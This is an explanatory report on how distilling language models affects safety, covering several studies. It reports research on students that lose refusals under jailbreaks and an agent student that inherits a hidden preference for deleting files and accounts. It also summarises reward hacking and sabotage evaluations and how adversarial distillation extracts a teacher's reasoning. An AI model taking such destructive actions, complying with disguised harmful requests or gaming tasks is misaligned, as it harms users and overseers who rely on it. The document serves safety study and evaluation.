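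The student must learn to recall and apply a policy that it is no longer shown, so training saves the computation of reading the policy with every query. Guan and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student. Pathmanathan and Huang tested the harder case of a weaker student, with seven teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion. Six of the seven teachers had themselves been distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

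Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer. Teacher size mattered more for the students' general ability than for their safety. After learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the largest student lost about half its score on tests of knowledge and school mathematics.

The students were also inconsistent, sometimes failing to refuse harmful requests that they had learned to refuse. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had first produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time.

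#### Traces of the old model

To find out where the unsafe answers came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each distilled student with the same model before training. They calculated the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities and averaged it over the response. The average tended to be lower for unsafe responses, which means the student's predictions were closer to those it made before training. The two models' internal activations at the end of a response were also more alike when the response was unsafe.

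This suggests having the student write eight answers and keeping the one whose activations differ most from the old model's. With the same layer used for every student, this method reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on three sets of prompts, while choosing at random made almost no difference. It also lowered scores by 8% in mathematics and 11% on the knowledge test. Because it requires eight answers and a copy of the old model, it uses much of the computation that distillation was meant to save.

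The resemblance does not prove that the old model's knowledge caused the unsafe answers. Training rewarded a new style of careful reasoning that led to safe answers. If training had little effect on a prompt, the response will look more like the old model's and is also more likely to be unsafe. The safety classifier, Llama Guard, both filtered the training data and judged the results, so the students may have learned some of its blind spots.

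### Safe answers with faulty reasoning

A filter that checks whether a response is safe can still let through reasoning that makes poor safety training data. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four models on 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to jailbreaks, all of which a safety classifier had accepted. The strongest attack in their tests, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the model's answers, succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 in 66% of cases before this training and 54% after it.

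They found five faults in the training responses:

- **No awareness of the risk.** The reasoning never recognizes that the request is harmful.
- **Strong vacillation.** It recognizes the harm but hesitates over whether to help anyway.
- **Weak vacillation.** It rejects the harmful request but considers going along with the disguise, such as a character the prompt asks it to play.
- **Harmful additions.** It mentions dangerous details while explaining why it should refuse.
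- **Inconsistency.** It decides to refuse, but the answer complies.

The classifier removed most examples of the other faults, so the share of responses with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. In an experiment on the 7-billion-parameter student, removing only the other four faults did not reduce attack success, but removing weak vacillation as well cut it from 45% to 21%. The student apparently learned to take the disguise seriously and went further than the teacher had.

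Discarding every faulty response would have left only 6.6% of the data, so Zhang, Loye and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to look for risks first and refuse at once if it found any. They also tried shorter traces from GPT-4o, a template that goes through eight categories of harm, and a fixed refusal with no reasoning. The table averages their results over the four models and, for attack success, also over three types of prompt.

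| Safety training data | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 2.0% | 64.8% |
| Filtered DeepSeek-R1 responses | 40.8% | 1.9% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 told to refuse at once | 5.7% | 7.5% | 62.7% |
| Short reasoning | 6.8% | 6.9% | 63.7% |
| Template | 4.2% | 9.4% | 64.1% |
| Fixed refusal, no reasoning | 31.5% | 4.8% | 56.0% |

A short check worked about as well as a long deliberation, so recognizing an ordinary harmful request seems to be one of the tasks that compress well. Removing the reasoning altogether made Qwen3-14B very safe but made the 7-billion-parameter student no safer, and it badly damaged the reasoning of two models. The attack figures come from only 50 harmful questions, so small differences between the successful methods mean little.

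### Traits that pass through harmless data

Students can also acquire unwanted behaviour from data that contains no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher told to love cats continues sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers may then name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same model.

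Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a weakened ability to refuse passes to a student. They altered the teacher's activations to suppress refusal, had it answer about 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. They then gave the student 100 harmful prompts and calculated

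transfer ratio = (student's unsafe rate − control student's) / (altered teacher's unsafe rate − normal teacher's)

The control student learned from the unaltered teacher. With the strongest alteration, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of the prompts, its student to 60% and the control student to 6%, so the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61. The Llama 2 student picked up less of its teacher's unsafe behaviour. It gave unsafe answers to only 5% of prompts when the altered teacher did so for 45%, and to 25% when the teacher did so for 94%. The answers were ordinary prose, so a more compliant tone may have transmitted some of the effect. Konig and colleagues did not test whether altering the activations in a random direction would do similar damage.

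#### An agent that prefers to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, looked for the same effect in agents that use tools. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for 60 tasks that did not call for deletion. They removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "clean" or "discard", and trained a student on the rest. The test tasks allowed either a destructive action or a reversible one, such as archiving a file.

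| Model | Destructive first choice, single turn | Episodes ending in destruction, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |
| Student of a teacher trained to prefer reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |

The last two rows show why an experiment like this needs controls. Training on short plans taught every student to commit to an action immediately, and in a single-turn test some of those actions were destructive. Most of this general effect disappeared when agents could investigate before acting, but the specific preference for deletion remained.

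The result also varied widely across the three runs, with single-turn rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. A second language model, asked to look for any hint of destruction in the remaining plans, flagged only one in 1,200, and removing it did not weaken the transfer. The filter had removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans, so the selection of tasks that remained may itself have carried a signal that no single plan contained. Students tended to be more destructive when the filter had kept fewer plans, but that pattern could be due to chance.

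The students usually obeyed explicit prohibitions. On tasks that forbade destruction, they chose it in at most 3% of cases in nearly every run. They also did not learn their teacher's habit of deleting only after a trigger phrase, although the teacher had learned it less thoroughly.

Both experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA. If that is right, students trained by updating all their weights may be much less susceptible to it. The effect also appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

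### Repairs

More safety training can reverse much of the damage. Zhang, Lei and colleagues trained all six DeepSeek students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety questions with general reasoning. Average accuracy in identifying risks rose from 74.0% to 83.1%, above the 76.2% of the instruction-trained baselines, and harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. The largest drop on a reasoning test was about 4 points, in programming.

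Another approach, described by Lee, Park and colleagues in *THINKSAFE* (2026), uses the student's own responses instead of an outside teacher's. They tell the student that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then keep its reasoning and answer if a safety classifier accepts them. They remove the instruction before training the student on these responses. For harmless prompts, they train it on its ordinary answers. The method relies on the student still being able to explain a refusal when told to give one.

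The mathematical argument for using the student's own answers starts from its original distribution p over responses to a prompt. Let α be the probability that the classifier accepts a response. Any new distribution r that gives only accepted responses then satisfies

KL(r, p) = −ln α + KL(r, p⁺)

where p⁺ is the student's own distribution restricted to accepted responses. The first term is unavoidable. If the student answers safely 20% of the time, it is 1.61 nats. The second term is zero only if r equals p⁺, so a teacher that phrases its refusals differently changes the student more than necessary. The instruction to refuse also changes the phrasing, and the method has the advantage only if that change is smaller than the teacher's. A smaller change should help preserve the student's other abilities, but it does not by itself make the student safer.

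Lee and colleagues compared their method with SafeChain and STAR-1, which both use larger teachers. SafeChain takes its traces from DeepSeek-R1, while STAR-1's teacher reasons from written policies. The score in the table averages the rates of harmful responses on three tests and the rate of refusing harmless prompts, so lower is better.

| Student | Before | Own answers | SafeChain | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
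| DeepSeek student, 1.5 billion | 50.2% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek student, 7 billion | 43.7% | 29.5% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek student, 8 billion | 39.1% | 19.1% | 33.7% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 19.6% | 4.5% | 29.4% | 15.4% |

Training the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek student on STAR-1 made it safer than training it on its own answers, but lowered its average reasoning score from 67.7% to 64.5%. Training on its own answers left the score almost unchanged at 67.6%. A teacher can be incompatible with a student even when the two are similar in size. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when it was trained on safety data written by the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student.

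In on-policy self-distillation, the student answers the prompt normally while a frozen copy of itself, told to refuse harmful requests, corrects each token. For Qwen3-0.6B, this gave a safety score of 28.9% (lower is better) and a reasoning score of 45.7%, slightly better than the 29.7% and 44.0% from training on a fixed set of self-generated answers, but it took 37 hours instead of 3. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless prompts brought the fixed-set method to 26.4% and 45.5% in about three and a half hours. Correcting the student's responses during training is therefore not clearly worth the extra time here, where refusals are fairly short and the fixed dataset already comes from the student.

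These gains may be somewhat inflated, because Llama Guard both selected the training answers and judged the harmfulness tests. Training on self-generated data avoids introducing unsafe behaviour from another model, but it cannot remove unsafe behaviour that the classifier does not detect.

### Model size and length of interaction

The largest student in these before-and-after comparisons has 70 billion parameters, and most have 14 billion or fewer. Within that range, the effect of distillation does not change consistently with student size. Training on o1-mini's refusals raised the jailbreak rate by 2.6 points in Qwen3-8B and 0.9 points in Qwen3-14B, but in the Chinese tests the larger students lost the most accuracy. Larger Qwen2.5 students also picked up the preference for deletion, and their destructive choices rose by 29 points at 14 billion parameters and 16 points at 32 billion.

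Nearly all the tests consist of one prompt and one response. They show that a student can lose or gain the ability to refuse a request, but provide little evidence of how it behaves over a long task. The longer tests are narrow. The phishing conversations could reveal little loss of safety, because Llama 3.3 already attacked in 96% of them. The deletion experiment allowed at most eight turns with a few simulated tools. In a more realistic test of command-line work, a student with a different unsafe habit showed it first in only 2 of 26 tasks, too few to distinguish from chance.

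These comparisons do not include frontier systems. Li, Zhen and colleagues tested commercial models from late 2025, and on one set of harmful requests without an attack, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe responses to 0.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9%. These low rates show that strong models can refuse such requests reliably, but without a matching score from before distillation, or from a separate teacher, we cannot tell what distillation changed. DeepSeek's students are also a poor guide to frontier systems, because DeepSeek released them without the reinforcement learning it gave their teacher.

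## When a safety check on the teacher holds for the student

Safety testing is slow and expensive, so a developer with a well-tested teacher has reason to reuse the results for its student. The results carry over if the two models respond similarly enough, and probability theory gives an exact condition for how similar they must be.

### How close the two models must be

For any prompt, the teacher and the student each have a probability distribution over whole responses. The total variation distance between these distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of responses. The unsafe responses are one such set, so if the distance is at most δ, the two models' failure rates on that prompt differ by at most δ. If the teacher fails 0.2% of the time and δ is one percentage point, the student could fail up to 1.2% of the time, six times as often as the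 teacher.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a student that rewords every answer can be just as safe as its teacher even when the distance between them is nearly 1.

Training usually tracks a different quantity, the KL divergence per token. The divergences at successive tokens add up to the divergence between whole responses, and Pinsker's inequality converts that total into a limit on the total variation distance:

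δ ≤ √(KL / 2)

An average divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. The inequality then allows the failure rates to differ by up to 71 percentage points, which is too much for a useful guarantee. The table gives the limit for other cases, in percentage points.

| Divergence per token (nats) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | 71 | No limit |
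| 0.0001 | 7 | 22 | 55 |
| 0.000001 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 5.5 |

To guarantee that the teacher's and student's results on a safety check differ by at most one percentage point, the divergence between the two models over the whole response must be no more than 0.0002 nats. Kini and colleagues measured a divergence of about 350 nats between a distilled model and its instruction-trained counterpart.

The worst case under Pinsker's inequality could plausibly occur. Suppose the first token of a response determines whether the model refuses a harmful request. The teacher refuses 99.9% of the time and the student 36.5%, and they agree exactly on every later token. The divergence is 1 nat at the first token but averages only 0.001 nats per token over a 1,000-token response, despite the large difference in refusal rates.

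The limit also depends on whose responses the divergence is averaged over, which in this example are the teacher's. If the developer measures the divergence on the student's own responses and again finds a total of 1 nat, a student of the same teacher can fail at most about 22% of the time, because this version of the divergence heavily penalizes responses that the teacher almost never gives. That limit is still far too loose to certify a student, but it is a reason to compare the models on the student's responses.

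A guarantee against attackers needs a limit on the distance between the two models that holds for every prompt. If the distance only averages 0.001 over ordinary prompts, the models could disagree completely on one prompt in a thousand, and an attacker would look for such prompts.

### Testing the student directly

Showing that a student rarely fails takes far less effort than showing that it closely matches its teacher. A student that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent trials (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so if a student passes them all, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, so showing a rate below 0.01% takes 30,000 trials. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to 0.16%.

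The calculation requires no knowledge of the teacher or how the student works, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses a fifth of the unsafe responses, 3,000 apparent successes show only that the failure rate is below about 0.125%. The student must also be tested with the settings it will have in use. Defended versions of KataGo, for example, reliably beat an adversary when they used a long search but still lost many games when they used a short one.

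The limit holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If the limit is 0.1%, a student used a million times on such inputs could fail up to 1,000 times. An attacker can cause failures much more often by searching for prompts that trigger them, and random trials do not measure how hard those prompts are to find.

The teacher's results cannot replace trials of the student. The student's failure rate is at most the teacher's rate plus the rate at which the student fails where the teacher would not. To estimate the second rate, the developer has to run the student and judge its responses, which measures the student's failure rate directly. The teacher's record is more useful as a source of test cases, because prompts on which the teacher failed are worth trying on the student.

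### A teacher designed to tolerate the student's errors

Researchers in control engineering have obtained guarantees that pass from teacher to student. Model predictive control is a common way to run machines and chemical plants. At every step, the controller predicts how the system would respond to different sequences of inputs, finds the best sequence by optimization, applies its first input and repeats the process. This resembles searching before each move in a game, and a network trained to copy the controller's decisions is a distilled student.

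Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, designed the teacher to allow for the student's errors. Their controller adjusts the flow of coolant to keep a simulated chemical reactor within limits on temperature and concentration. They set a tolerance of 0.0051 for the difference between the student's output and the teacher's, about a quarter of a percent of the flow's range. The teacher plans within tighter limits, so that an error of this size at every step cannot push the reactor past the real ones. The teacher's safety proof therefore also covers any student that stays within the tolerance.

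The check ran the student from random starting states and compared its choice with the teacher's at every step. A run passed only if every error stayed within the tolerance until the reactor reached a region where a simple controller is provably safe. Because the student chose the inputs, the test covered the states its own errors led to and so accounted for compounding errors.

The student passed 99.87% of 34,980 runs. Hertneck and colleagues then used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. For 99% confidence, the margin is

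√(ln(2 / 0.01) / (2 × 34,980)) = 0.87 percentage points

With 99% confidence, the student is therefore safe when started from at least 99% of states drawn in the same way. Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound here, since an exact calculation with about 45 failed runs would raise it to about 99.8%. The bound is also conservative because a run counts as failed whenever the student exceeds the tolerance, even if the reactor stays within its limits.

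The method works only if a network can meet the tolerance. Hertneck and colleagues calculated that, in the same reactor, an older robust design would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, far too small for a network to achieve.

#### A limit that holds everywhere

Random testing leaves some probability of failure. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replaced it with a limit on the error in every state. Their argument uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a controller's output can change as the state changes. Let L₁ and L₂ be the constants for the teacher and the student, and let d be the distance from a state to the nearest training point. Then

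error ≤ error at the training point + (L₁ + L₂) × d

In the example, another simulated reactor, the student's error at the training points had to be at most 0.01, and the constants were 3.15 and 3.5. To keep the total error within a tolerance of 0.05, every state had to lie within 0.006 of a training point. With four state variables, this took 6.4 million training points. The largest error in 16,000 test decisions was 0.0009, far smaller than the proof required.

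The certificate depends on two assumptions that may not hold. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the teacher's constant from 10,000 sampled states, so a steeper region between the samples would invalidate the limit. The proof also requires the nearby training point to lie in the same smooth region of the teacher's rule, and they note that covering the space densely does not ensure this.

#### A check at every step

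A third approach makes no assumption about the student's accuracy. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) trained a student to output a plan of ten inputs instead of only the next one. Before acting, the program simulates the plan and uses it if the system would stay within its limits, end in a safe region and incur no greater cost than under a fallback plan. The fallback is the rest of the last accepted plan, with one input from a simple safe controller added at the end.

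Without this check, the student kept a simulated quadcopter within its limits in only 84.8% of runs. In one failure, the quadcopter flew acceptably for 0.6 seconds and crashed into a wall 0.3 seconds later. With the check, every run was safe, and the program used the fallback in about 8% of steps. Simulating one plan is much faster than finding the best one, so the program kept nearly all of the student's speed.

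| Student | State variables | Training points | Basis of the guarantee | Speed compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor (Hertneck and colleagues) | 2 | 1.6 million | Random tests of the student | Over 200 times as fast |
| Reactor (Alsmeier and colleagues) | 4 | 6.4 million | Limit on the error in every state | 35 times as fast |
| Quadcopter (Hose and colleagues) | 10 | 9.6 million | Check and fallback at every step | Thousands of times as fast |

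All three guarantees require a mathematical model of the system. The check in the quadcopter experiment is reliable because the simulation predicts exactly what the quadcopter will do. Hose and colleagues leave the handling of errors in that model to future work.

### A student simple enough to verify

Another solution is to choose a type of student that a computer can analyze completely. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) distilled neural networks into decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of simple tests, such as whether a ball is left of a certain point, and the results determine the action.

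Their method, VIPER, follows DAgger in having the teacher label states that the student reaches. It also draws training examples in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s,a)

where V(s) is the value of state s if the teacher plays on, and the second term is the value after the worst available action. States in which a mistake would be costly therefore appear more often, however rare they are. This directly addresses the low weight of rare positions in ordinary training. For the Atari game *Pong*, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play perfectly, while plain DAgger needed 7,967.

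The clearest result comes from a simplified version of *Pong* with one paddle and a wall. The teacher network and a 31-node decision tree both averaged a perfect score over 50 games. Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that the tree never loses. They wrote the ball's movement and the tree's decisions as linear conditions, and used a solver to look for any starting state from which the ball would not come back up within a fixed number of steps.

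The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the student's paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The original network handled this case correctly, so only the student had the fault. Fifty perfect games could not have ruled out this fault, because they show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. Bastani and colleagues repaired the student tree by adding one node, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. Each proof took less than five seconds.

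In this case, the student has a stronger guarantee than its teacher. The teacher network passed the same game tests, but nobody proved that it never loses, and Bastani and colleagues point out that it could have other faults.

Networks are much harder to check than trees. One experiment measured how far a state can change before the controller's action changes. The calculation took under 3 seconds for each of five states with the tree. With a network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

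VIPER's proofs cover small problems, with four to seven variables and inputs that already list quantities such as the ball's position. Harder tasks need larger trees. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly less than its teacher (4,014 against 4,189). *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot follow the decisions of such deep trees. That is a fair criticism of the trees as explanations, but a solver can still check them.

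### Why these methods do not cover language models

Both approaches need a precise definition of failure. A reactor is unsafe if its temperature leaves a certain range, and a *Pong* player fails if the ball gets past the paddle. No comparable formula defines a harmful response, and no equation predicts what a user will do with it.

The control methods also rely on small errors having small effects, which lets the teacher leave a margin for them. This does not hold in general for text, where changing one word can turn a refusal into compliance or reverse the meaning of a command that an agent is about to run.

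Covering the input space is also infeasible. Alsmeier and colleagues note that the number of training points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At the same rate, the 6.4 million points for their four-variable reactor would become about 10¹⁷ for a ten-variable system. A prompt of only 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible versions. A decision tree small enough for a solver to check could not produce fluent text either.

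Some parts of these methods transfer to language models. Hertneck and colleagues' sampling argument works for any student, but only covers inputs drawn in the same way as the samples. A developer could also imitate Hose and colleagues' check by screening each of the student's responses and passing doubtful ones to the teacher. But another learned model would have to do the screening, and it can make mistakes or be fooled by an attack. The quadcopter's guarantee comes from an exact simulation, which doesn't exist for most of a language model's tasks.

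### Inability and good behaviour

Without a proof, developers have to argue that a safety result for one model also holds for another. Whether the argument works depends on what the original test showed. A test may show that a model is unable to do something dangerous, or that it is able to but behaves well.

A finding that the teacher lacks a dangerous ability is easier to carry over to the student, because distillation usually reduces ability. If a teacher with full reasoning and tools cannot help someone build a weapon, a student that is weaker at the relevant tasks probably cannot either. But a student may lack a dangerous ability that its teacher has.

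Even so, a student's lower average score is not enough to show that a safety check on the teacher holds for it. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model beat the larger one at contest mathematics when both had reasoning switched off, and one of the students trained by Yu and colleagues far surpassed its teacher at joining letters. A student may also have abilities from its training before or after distillation. And because a small model is cheap to run, its users can afford more attempts. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student did better on AIME with a majority vote over 64 answers than DeepSeek-R1 does with a single answer. The comparison therefore has to measure the dangerous ability itself, using as much computation as a determined user could buy.

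The student has to learn good behaviour, and distillation can lose it like any other skill. A weaker student may fail to recognize a disguised request that its teacher would refuse. Measured safety sometimes improves after distillation and sometimes worsens, so the teacher's good record is weak evidence that the student is safe.

### What developers reuse in practice

Developers that release a small model beside a larger one publish a model card or system card describing the small model's tests. These documents are evidence about how companies reuse evaluations, but the small model was not necessarily distilled from the larger one.

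Google's practice largely follows the distinction between ability and behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* uses results for the larger Gemini 3 Pro to assess severe risks. Pro had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels, which are thresholds for abilities that could enable severe harm. Google argues that Flash is unlikely to reach them because it is less capable. For content safety, including child safety, the card reports results for Flash itself, which were similar to or better than those for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

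Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of severe risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. The argument from lower capability is reasonable for these risks if Flash is weaker in each area. The framework also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Lower capability is less reassuring here, because it may limit the damage a misaligned model could do but does not improve the model's goals.

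Later cards also rely on earlier ones for descriptions of methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card for its evaluation approach, which refers them to the *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card, which refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card. The cards for the smaller Flash-Lite models form a similar chain, from *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* to *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* to Gemini 3 Pro. Although they reuse descriptions, the cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite all include results from the company's own safety tests. But a reader has to follow several links to learn how Google obtained those results, and the 3.5 Flash results come from automated tests, not human evaluation.

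Anthropic tests its smaller models more fully. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes a model that was smaller and faster than the company's other recent models, yet it has separate sections on alignment, capacity for sabotage, whether the model's written reasoning is faithful, and reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in a task to score well. It also covers biological, autonomy and cyber risks.

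According to Anthropic's announcement, republished in CMSWire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude Haiku 4.5*, Haiku misbehaved significantly less often in an automated assessment than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.1. Testing it separately was worthwhile because reusing the larger models' results would have made it look worse than it was. Anthropic also found that Haiku posed only limited risks of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and released it under a less restrictive safety standard (ASL-2 instead of ASL-3).

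By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes this later model as less capable than the company's largest models but higher in alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models, though Anthropic still rates that risk as very low. A developer who checked only whether Sonnet 5 was more capable than the company's existing models would have missed the increase. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a faster and cheaper complement to Opus 5.5, also has its own system card.

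### The European rule for similar models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has an explicit rule for reusing evaluations. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, the Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

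A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The new model must meet three conditions:

- **No new danger.** The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- **No higher scores.** On light benchmarks of general abilities and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
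- **No known difference that raises the risk.** The developer knows of no difference in abilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is higher.

The reference model must also meet one of two conditions. Either it has completed the full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report, or it was on the market before the Code was published in 2025. A model that meets the second condition need not have gone through the full assessment. In both cases, the developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

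Independent outside evaluators then do not have to test the new model for that risk, and the developer does not have to give outside researchers free access to it for monitoring after release. The developer must still run its own evaluations and explain in its report to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

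These conditions require the developer to measure abilities and compare the scores, but for behavioural tendencies and safeguards, it only has to know of no harmful difference. Distillation can change these tendencies and safeguards without changing a benchmark score. The Code does require a safety margin for uncertainty, and a regulator could argue that the published evidence of safety changes after distillation gives a developer reasonable grounds for doubt. A clearer rule would require the developer to compare the models' behaviour directly whenever the new model is distilled from the reference model.

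Under a separate exemption in the Code, which depends only on capability, a developer need not protect a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can already download. The argument from lower capability is strongest here because a thief would gain little.

### Distillation without permission

A developer can also train a student on another company's model without permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls this adversarial distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026) and distinguishes it from distillation within a company or under a permissive license. The Forum is mainly concerned that the student may gain the teacher's abilities without the teacher's safeguards. It warns that, in programming, such a student may have learned "little, if any, of the safety training" of its source.

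The brief describes how people extract training data. They may ask the teacher to write out its reasoning, fix reasoning they supply, or explain how it grades answers. They may also train a second model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and reward the student when the second model cannot tell them apart. The Forum acknowledges that all these requests can have innocent purposes, which makes the practice hard to detect.

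But the Forum gives no measurements of how safe the resulting students are, and its claim is more convincing for some safeguards than for others. Filters, usage monitoring and account bans operate outside the teacher's network, so a student trained on the teacher's answers cannot inherit them. Someone who collects only answers about mathematics and programming will also get few examples of the teacher refusing requests.

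Whether the student refuses harmful requests depends partly on the model it started from. If that model already had safety training, some of its effect may survive distillation. Deliberately training the student to copy refusals does not guarantee that it will refuse harmful requests, as the small students trained on o1-mini's answers showed.

The argument from lower capability is also only partly reassuring here. The Forum says distillation transfers abilities with minimal loss. That is too optimistic for many of the small students in the experiments above, but a large student can come much closer to its teacher, as DeepSeek's full-size student did. The original developer cannot see which model someone else has trained, what other data went into it or how capable it is, so it has no basis for applying its own test results to that model.
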